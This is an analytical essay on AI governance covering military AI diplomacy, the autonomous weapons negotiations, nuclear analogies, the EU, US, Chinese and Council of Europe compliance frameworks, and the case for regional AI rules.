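The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, first took up military AI in 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the Assembly's earlier AI resolutions covered only peaceful uses, while smaller groups of countries discussed military uses elsewhere.

The United States, China and more than 50 other countries endorsed a call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. They acknowledged that an army that adopts AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage, but also that "premature adoption" without enough research, testing and assurance may cause unintended harm. Few diplomatic texts address hasty deployment so directly, though the signatories did not say how much testing is enough.

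At the same summit, the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration states that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". It calls for military AI to be rigorously tested throughout its life and for people to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but each government decides for itself whether it meets these standards.

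The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, then took the subject to the UN. In the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), member states affirmed that international law applies throughout "the life cycle of artificial intelligence capabilities" and stressed the "responsible application" of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* lists the resolution's main concerns as accountability for errors, trust in AI decisions and preventing an AI-driven arms race.

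The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarizes the views that governments had submitted. It covers "opportunities and challenges", in that order. António Guterres compiled it without prejudice to any government's position, so it reflects what governments were willing to put in writing more than his own opinion. He had already called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons to be concluded by 2026.

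NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, comes closest to the language of a race. The allies wrote that AI could "strengthen our technological edge" but would also "escalate the speed of the threats we face", and one of their aims was to "accelerate and mainstream AI adoption". They attached six principles to adoption: lawfulness, accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Unlike Hegseth in his Pentagon memorandum, they did not list testing among the obstacles to adoption.

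### The American reversal

In October 2024 the United States co-sponsored the draft that became the UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. A year later it voted against the resolution's successor. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that a General Assembly committee approved the new text by 166 votes to 5, with Russia also opposed. Both countries opposed a second resolution, on military AI and nuclear weapons.

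The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, had less support than the first. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. The United States and China did not endorse them. China had also declined to endorse the outcome of the 2024 summit in Seoul.

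The principles were voluntary, so fear of a binding treaty doesn't easily explain the American reversal. Race thinking is a plausible cause, because between the two UN votes Trump took office and made American dominance in AI official policy. But the administration also distrusts UN processes in general, and the later resolution did more than repeat the first. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, reports that the General Assembly agreed in 2025 to hold informal exchanges on military AI the following year. A government could object to more UN meetings without believing in a race.

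### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A diplomat who brings AI to this forum is already treating it as something that might be banned.

The convention's 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 they asked a group of governmental experts to agree on elements of a future "instrument", without settling whether it would be a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system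 still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

The draft prohibits armed forces from using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also calls on states to limit which types of target a system can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should make sure that the system cannot significantly change its mission through machine learning in the field, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself.

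Under the draft, states should conduct "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" before deploying autonomous weapons. If governments widely adopted this, they would have an international standard for judging whether an army had fielded such a weapon too soon. But diplomats use "should" for recommendations, and the draft does not define what test results would be good enough. The experts assigned duties to states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and wrote that the laws of war impose none on machines. They assigned none specifically to companies, and did not mention a race or the pace of development.

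Many of the prohibitions restate existing law. The ban on aiming autonomous weapons at civilians, for example, already applies to all weapons. In September 2026, when the group was about to adopt its final report, Türkiye's delegate said that the text created no new legal obligations, did not require constant human control over a weapon and should not become a step towards a binding treaty, according to a UN transcript. She added that it should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

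At the same meeting, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition applies to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This prevents a government from exempting an autonomous weapon by calling it defensive. If officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the targets. If they only tell the weapon to attack tanks and it decides which ones, it falls under the definition.

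### What the United States and Russia removed

According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that the group had adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats weakened the text before its adoption, spending nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the last day. They removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

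IANS, citing Human Rights Watch, also reports that the final text no longer refers to the design and development of these weapons, or to explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who was responsible. The legal basis narrowed from international law as a whole to the laws of war, leaving out human rights law. The text still requires human control and judgement.

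Some of these losses are smaller than they look because the wording was recent. "Predictable", "reliable", "explainability" and "traceability" do not appear in the December 2025 draft, so delegates must have added them during 2026 before the United States and Russia took them out. But that draft did mention ethical considerations, design and development, and international law in general, so in those cases the two countries removed older wording. The loss of "development" matters most for hasty deployment, because faults are easiest to fix during development.

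American officials had accepted very similar words elsewhere. Reliability and traceability are among both NATO's principles and the five that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The most likely reason for the difference is that those principles are voluntary, while the Geneva text may become the basis of a treaty. The race between the United States and China explains it less well, because Russia, a minor competitor in frontier AI, wanted many of the same deletions. This suggests that the United States and Russia were both protecting their freedom to use weapons they already have or plan to build.

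In the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had fundamentally changed the text at the last minute, but the delegate still wanted to use it as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached the same conclusion.

### The November conference

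In November the member states met in Geneva to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The states gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding.

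JURIST attributes the block to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes it to Russia. Decisions required consensus, so there was no vote to show which states would have given way. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

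Both sides of the argument cited the speed of technological change. Austria's delegate had said in September that governments should agree on rules quickly because rapid technological advances "leave us no more time to dwell". Hegseth also cited speed, but concluded that the military should remove barriers. Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" which could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. None of these positions depends on who is ahead in AI.

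Supporters of a treaty could leave this forum for the General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons expressed concern about arms races and called for informal consultations in New York. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists Russia, Belarus and North Korea as opponents, and China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine among the countries that abstained. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) refers to the experts' work "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots counts 98 potential supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes some of them only as open to negotiating. A treaty among these states could be much stricter than anything Russia would accept, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons.

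| Text | What AI is | Race and speed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO strategy, 2021 and 2024 | A technology to adopt faster, under six principles | Seeks an "edge"; fears faster threats | Open to members only |
| REAIM summits, 2023–2026 | A technology to use responsibly | In 2023, warned against both slow and premature adoption | China in 2024; China and the United States in 2026 |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Capabilities" to test and use responsibly | No race to win | China and Russia |
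| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | "Capabilities" to apply responsibly | An arms race is a danger | The United States and Russia opposed its 2025 successor |
| Experts' draft on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Part of a weapon system | Neither | Nobody blocked the weaker final text |

### What the wording does

When a government promises to use AI responsibly, it has already decided to use it, and the remaining question is how, which is usually answered with training, testing and a clear chain of command. If diplomats call AI a weapon, they first have to ask whether anyone should have it at all. Officials who want to adopt AI quickly therefore have a reason to prefer the word "capability", even if they have never mentioned an arms race.

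The choice of word also reflects the range of military uses of AI. Armies use AI to schedule repairs and translate documents, and nobody would propose banning these uses internationally. UNODA's examples of military AI include help with decisions and with catching pirates. A text that covers all these uses has to be general, and governments will accept duties that apply to all of them only if those duties are mild.

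AI systems that propose targets but leave the final decision to people fall outside the experts' definition of an autonomous weapon, however little time those people have to check each proposal. The American military used AI this way in the war with Iran. Such systems are covered instead by the general texts on responsible use, which are vaguer and which the United States has stopped supporting. An army could therefore rush the riskiest kind of decision aid into use without breaching any of the prohibitions that diplomats have spent years drafting.

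Declarations are poor evidence of what armed forces do. The United States sponsored the UN resolution on responsible military AI in late 2024, around the time the Pentagon's responsible-AI council stopped meeting. It voted against the next resolution in 2025, yet the Pentagon's 2023 directive requiring appropriate human judgement over the use of force was still in place. IANS reports that a revised directive, which Trump ordered in June 2026, had not appeared by late September. The revised directive and the records of tests that the military ran or waived will show more about American practice than either vote. Outsiders have little evidence of Chinese and Russian practice except votes and speeches.

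### The nuclear comparison

People who want stronger agreements often look to the history of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most of the scholars it discusses draw on particular episodes and institutions, often to show what would fail, and do not think AI is just like a nuclear bomb.

One favourite comparison is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study argues that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Chinese commentators objected on similar grounds to Amodei's plan for a slowdown that preserved America's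 advantage. By contrast, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

Scholars also compare advanced chips to the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Both are physical, hard to make and produced by few suppliers, so governments can restrict them more easily than they can restrict knowledge. These scholars acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because others can copy a released model without repeating the training. More speculatively, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt mutually assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

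Hatz finds that scholars tend to share Scharre's view that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though they accept that military uses of AI could produce one. Many also doubt that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could serve as a model for AI. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software changes faster than inspectors can work, and companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in the early nuclear programmes. Some scholars instead expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge. The current mix of UN, summit and NATO texts already looks rather like one.

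Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful despite the differences because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid plans that have failed before, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is fair, but her selection of works favours that conclusion. She included only those that engaged with the nuclear case and drew recommendations from it, so scholars who dismissed the analogy without pursuing it further are less likely to appear. She also left out works on extending existing law to AI weapons, the issue diplomats in Geneva are debating.

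Safety research alone may not make a race harmless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which the review covers, combines the nuclear security dilemma with the economics of patent races to model states that use a risky technology too early. In this model, investing in safety can increase the overall risk, because a state that feels safer may deploy a less mature system sooner.

Nuclear power offers a more practical lesson about deployment than nuclear weapons do. One of the works recommends a principle from reactor regulation called affirmative safety, which requires developers to show that certain risks are below a preset limit. An AI developer would then have to prove that a system was ready, so regulators would no longer have to prove that it was dangerous.

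## How do laws, standards and compliance documents frame AI?

Compliance documents are the laws, standards, codes and frameworks that set out what organisations must do, or show, to use AI acceptably. Nobody can inspect "AI" in general, so the people who draft these documents choose something narrower that can be inspected. Diplomats in Geneva asked armies to test autonomous weapons but did not define a passing result.

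An inspector's questions about software that sorts job applications depend on how the rules classify it. If it counts as a product with hazards, the inspector asks how often it makes mistakes and whether the instructions warn about them. If it counts as part of a process, the inspector asks who in the company is responsible for it and what they do about complaints. If it counts as a risk to rights, the inspector asks whether the company treats applicants fairly and lets them challenge a rejection. The inspector can check all of this without knowing which country leads in AI.

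### A product with hazards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes its method from the laws on machinery, toys and medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Below it are high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding on loans and assisting in surgery. For systems at the third level, such as chatbots, the main requirement is that people are told they are dealing with AI. The Act places no duties on most other software.

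The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, and make sure that people can oversee it and that it is accurate, robust and secure. The developer must demonstrate all this in a conformity assessment before selling the system. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, developers carry out this assessment themselves, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

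This method depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the developer specifies. That works well for a program that only scores exams, but badly for a model that can also write malware and plan a holiday. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which it regulates by capability. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

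### A process to manage

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, applies to how an organisation works and has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A bank that follows it would make someone responsible for its AI, work out whom each system could harm, measure those risks, and deal with the most serious ones first. The framework covers harm to people, organisations and the environment, but lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. It does not require the bank to send its results to anyone.

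NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. According to AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, however, laws in states including Texas refer to it in "safe harbor" provisions, which give some legal protection to companies that comply. Version 1.0 was still current in April 2026, and NIST had not published a draft of its replacement.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, also concerns the organisation. It requires an AI policy, risk assessments, assessments of how systems affect people and society, internal audits and a routine for correcting faults. Unlike NIST's framework, it lets a company hire an outside auditor and receive a certificate. Certification is voluntary, but a customer can make it a condition of a contract. The certificate is useful evidence that a company has a process for finding and fixing problems, but a company with a good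 process can still release a bad model.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, regulators presume that a system complies if it meets a harmonised standard, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal.

### A risk to rights, or to social order

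In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI that is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, mainly from governments' use of AI. Countries can apply the same principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which lets them choose how strictly to regulate business. They must have procedures for assessing AI's risks, but they design these themselves.

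The convention is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, from the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member countries. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so European companies will probably notice little difference.

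China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services that offer AI-generated content to the public in mainland China. They cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, but their most distinctive provisions address content that threatens the state or social order. Only services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a recommended national standard, in effect since November 2025, testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

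| Document | What it regulates | Main harm | Evidence | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems, by purpose; general-purpose models, by capability | Injury and violations of rights | Technical documentation and conformity assessment | Binding, but high-risk duties have not started |
| NIST framework | How an organisation handles AI risk | Harm to people, organisations and the environment | Whatever the organisation chooses to record | Voluntary |
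| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Badly controlled AI | Policies, impact assessments and audits | Voluntary, with certificates |
| Council of Europe convention | Government use and, more loosely, private use | Damage to rights, democracy and the rule of law | Procedures that each country designs | Not yet in force |
| China's generative AI rules | Content services for the public | Illegal or destabilising content | Security assessment, registration and labels | Binding |

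### Do "safety" and "risk" mean the same thing everywhere?

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the United States, the EU and China use the same words for different things, so agreement on "AI safety" can hide the fact that they are not talking about the same thing. They argue that this explains the differences between national rules better than rivalry does.

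They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but did not publish a full list. They joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, then moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To find out whether two terms, x and y, appear together more often than chance would predict, they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

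NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang removed links with low scores, but kept some of these links for "protected" terms such as "AI" and "safety" if the linked terms appeared together often enough.

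Guo and Zhang then measured each term's importance in two ways. They counted how many other terms it links to, and they calculated its eigenvector centrality, which is high when the terms it links to also score highly. They interpreted eigenvector centrality as showing where governments exercise power. The published figures imply that each network has 50 terms, so a term can have at most 49 links.

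| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with most links | "high risk" (18) | "risk" (19) | *anquan*, safety or security (14) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest term to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |

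Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this mismatch "structural incommensurability" and believe technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

### What the word networks can prove

The American result rests on very little text. The window moves one word at a time, so a single occurrence of a word falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 American windows, so it probably occurs only once in the American corpus, almost next to "safety". The same is true of "reliability", the second-closest term. Judging from the published scores, there are only about 2,000 windows for the United States, compared with roughly 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China.

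NPMI also favours rare words that happen to appear near the term being studied. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in 14 of the 280 windows that contain "safety" (5 per cent). In the European texts, it appears in 141 of 1,626 (about 9 per cent). By this simpler measure, the EU connects safety with robustness more than the United States does, which is the opposite of what Guo and Zhang conclude. The word "harm" appears in more than half of the American "safety" windows but has a much lower NPMI score than "robustness" because it is common throughout the corpus.

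The link counts don't support the theory either. "Right" has 18 links in the American network and 15 in the European one, although the EU is supposed to be the rights-focused jurisdiction. Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node", but it has 14 links, the same number as "safety" has in each of the other two networks. Their rule for protected terms may also have made some of these words look more central than they otherwise would.

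Language also complicates the comparison, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", while English-speaking officials have to choose between them. A fairer comparison would combine the two English words before examining which words are linked to them. The choice of texts also matters, because a product law will naturally mention conformity assessment more than an executive order does. Trump has since revoked Biden's order, so part of the American network reflects a policy that no longer exists.

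Even a perfect network would show only which words appear near each other. A pharmacist and a car maker use very different words to talk about safety, but both mean that people should not get hurt. Official definitions are better evidence of meaning, and for "risk" they suggest more agreement than the network does. NIST defines it as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which is almost the same as the definition in the AI Act.

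Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do. The rules support their practical point more than the networks do. A program that sorts CVs inside a company is high-risk in the EU. China's generative AI rules would not cover it, because it does not offer content to the public, and under NIST's framework the company could decide what to check. An official would therefore be wrong to assume that "safe" means the same approval in all three places.

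This makes cooperation harder but not impossible. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their incident channel without agreeing on a name for the talks. They still have to agree on what counts as an incident. Guo and Zhang's theory would predict that this will be difficult, because American officials might think first of a system failure and Chinese officials of a threat to public order. Researchers could test the theory more directly by giving regulators in all three places the same system and test results and asking what further evidence they would need.

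Different rules do not make rivalry a worse explanation for the lack of agreement, because two governments can regulate chatbots for different reasons and still compete for the same chips.

### Why the EU delayed its own rules

None of the three networks includes "race" or "competition" among its 50 terms, though the English lists seem to draw on a limited vocabulary that may have left those words out. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, is the best place to look for competition language in a compliance text. It delayed the start of duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

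Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, connects the change to talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" and to the influence of Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. But the Omnibus itself, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives mostly practical reasons. In the 47 numbered paragraphs that explain their reasoning, the legislators mentioned competitiveness once, when asking for standards that would spare manufacturers duplicate tests and paperwork, and did not name any rival country.

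The EU's main stated reason for delaying the high-risk duties was that neither the technical standards nor the national enforcement authorities were ready on time, which was true. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk duties were originally due to start. Without the delay, companies would have had to prove compliance before any standard for doing so had been published. The EU therefore had good reason to wait, regardless of competition with China.

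Late standards explain only part of the Omnibus, however. Legislators also softened the duty to train staff in AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component, simplified registration and moved most rules for AI in machinery into the separate law on machines. These changes will outlast the shortage of standards. They respond to complaints about cost, and legislators were probably more receptive to those complaints because they wanted to help European companies compete. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a disagreement over the list of regulated products held up the deal that spring, which sounds more like a dispute between industries than a debate about China.

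The same legislators tightened other rules. From 2 December 2026, they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also gave the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise systems built on general-purpose models. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, found the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complained that Brussels had only bought time. A critic like Raposo would probably have been more satisfied if the race argument had determined the changes.

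Competition language can also support regulation. The European Commission says the AI Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally", presenting the rules themselves as a way to lead.

The delay can encourage hasty deployment. Until December 2027, a company can sell a new hiring system without the Act's conformity assessment. Under a grace period that the Omnibus clarified, a company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A developer with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to release it by November 2027. This incentive comes from the compliance deadline rather than foreign competition, and it is weaker for products that need frequent redesigns.

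The connection between race talk and a compliance text is easier to see in the United States. In its *Winning the Race* plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. It is hard to see how those deletions would help America beat China. As with the Pentagon's new definition of responsible AI, the race was the occasion for a change that addressed a domestic political dispute.

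### Where the rules stop

The AI Act does not apply to systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a soldier or a contractor operates them. From December 2027, the Act will require technical documentation, logs and human oversight for AI that a company uses to reject job applicants, but not for AI that an army uses to propose targets.

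The Council of Europe convention also excludes national defence altogether, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that this second exemption applies whatever kind of organisation carries out the work. The European Commission (2025) notes that such activities must still respect international human rights law, but the convention's own procedures would not check whether they do. China's generative AI rules cover only services for the public, so they do not apply to an army's internal systems. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 have no military exclusion, but an army can decline to use them.

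The word "exclusively" matters because a hospital and an air force can use the same model. Under the AI Act's preamble, a developer that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but the armed forces that use the system remain exempt. A European army could therefore buy a model that its developer had documented thoroughly and tested for civilian risks, then connect it to targeting software without further assessment under the Act. The earlier tests would have some value, since a model that invents facts for a doctor may also invent them for an intelligence officer. But they would not measure how often the model proposes the wrong building when officers are choosing targets quickly in wartime.

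The American military used Claude in Iran as one part of a larger targeting system. European law did not apply there, but the example shows why documents about a model cannot replace a test of the whole system in use. That test is left to the armed forces' own rules, some of which the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive, and to international texts that create no new legal obligations.

The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute puts national defence outside its remit, so race framing did not create these exclusions. But it could make them matter more. SecurityWeek warned that when international tensions are high, a government can describe almost anything as relevant to national security. If officials come to see all advanced AI as part of a contest with a rival power, they can argue that a police database, a power grid or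 a border system is exempt. The AI Act limits this argument by exempting only systems with an exclusively military or security purpose. The convention's wording is looser, and no court has tested it because the convention is not yet in force.

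## Should AI rules differ from region to region?

A company that sells one AI system in Brussels, Beijing and Hanoi already has to follow three sets of rules. Some people want a single universal rulebook instead, while others think the rules should fit the region. The case for regional rules has four premises:

- Regions differ in their laws and in how many inspectors, engineers and judges they have.
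- The harms and security threats that AI brings differ from place to place.
- People accept rules more readily if their own institutions wrote them.
- A universal text needs the consent of rivals who think they are in a race.

All four are at least partly true, but they support regional rules for some problems much better than for others.

### Laws and the people to enforce them

Legal systems can differ widely even within one region. Han-Wei Liu of Singapore Management University compared four Southeast Asian countries in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026). Vietnam has a comprehensive AI statute, Thailand a draft bill and Malaysia a proposed framework. Singapore has no AI act. It uses its existing laws, along with voluntary frameworks that it keeps revising. Liu thinks this can work because Singapore has technically capable regulators,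 so counting AI acts is a poor way to measure how well countries govern AI.

A country with fewer specialists than Singapore might struggle to copy its approach, but it might also struggle to enforce a European-style law. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and, like the EU's, sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. Two days earlier, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google had asked for an 18-month moratorium, according to *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026). The law went ahead, but it gave existing systems a year to comply, or 18 months in finance, education and healthcare. Kashyap accepts the delay but wants the time used to settle what suppliers must disclose, what records hospitals and banks must keep, and who responds when a model fails.

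Small states that try to write their own AI rules may end up adopting someone else's. Liu's comparison is somewhat reassuring because none of the four countries reproduced the EU's framework. They adopted similar principles but differed on scope, risk categories and liability, and Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia also used their AI legislation to build up domestic capabilities. Outsiders still try to influence the region. In November 2026, Australia set out to promote its AI safety standards in Southeast Asia while helping the United States take control of AI supply chains from China, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). Borrowing a good standard can save a small regulator years of work, but it is more worrying if a country has to accept the standard to get chips.

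A country also does not free itself from foreign technology by writing its own law. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A Vietnamese hospital that uses an American model needs the developer to disclose what it tested, whatever Vietnamese law requires.

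### Harms at home and harms abroad

Some of the worst failures of AI in government have been local. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which was meant to find mistaken welfare payments but led the government to cancel 400,000 wrongly issued debts. In the Netherlands, an algorithm that wrongly demanded the repayment of child benefits pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and the government resigned. Both failures involved national benefit rules and hurt residents, who could complain, sue and vote. A universal AI code would have been too general to cover either country's benefits in much detail.

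In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues similarly think that AI in healthcare may need different standards in different regions, because cultures weigh the trade-offs differently. They consider international agreement much more important for military AI and for systems developed in one region and used in another.

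Simple arithmetic shows why the location of the harm matters. Suppose that dropping a safety test is worth g to a region's economy and causes harm h, of which a share x falls abroad. A government that counts only its own people will drop the test if

g > (1 − x)h.

Suppose dropping the test would bring a country a gain (g) of 3 and cause total harm (h) of 4. If all the harm stays at home, the government keeps the test. If half the harm falls abroad, the country loses only 2, so the government drops the test, even though the world as a whole is worse off by 1. Regional rules are therefore most reliable when the region that writes them also suffers the consequences of bad ones. This isn't the case for a model that helps criminals attack power stations on other continents.

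Talk of a race makes the problem worse by raising g, the value officials place on speed. If they come to believe speed is worth 5, they will drop the test even when all the harm falls on their own citizens. Tallberg and colleagues warn that states with weaker regulation might gain an edge in military AI and so start a regulatory race to the bottom. Regional rules could then intensify the race, even though they were meant to make it less important.

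Companies can also threaten to leave. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 16 per cent of AI start-ups said they were considering stopping AI development or leaving the EU because of the AI Act. The survey is weak evidence that companies will leave, because it took place before the Act became law and did not separate stopping development from moving. Start-ups that dislike a bill also have a reason to exaggerate.

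Moving does not always let a company escape a region's AI rules. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a system on the European market, wherever they are based, so a developer that moves to Dubai still has to comply in order to sell in Paris. Rules about how developers train models are easier to escape, because training can happen anywhere. A developer might also abandon one small country's market to avoid an expensive test, but it would think harder about abandoning all of Southeast Asia. This gives small states a strong reason to write rules together.

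So far, not all governments have rushed to make their AI rules looser than other countries'. Vietnam passed Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI law even though the industry had asked for a moratorium. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI, but largely because the technical standards were late.

### What regional texts add

The best-known regional instrument is the *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024), which gives companies practical instructions that global declarations usually lack. It includes a template for assessing risks, and ASEAN asks companies to use the result to decide whether a person should make each decision, supervise the system, or let it work alone. ASEAN also advises governments on training workers and supporting start-ups.

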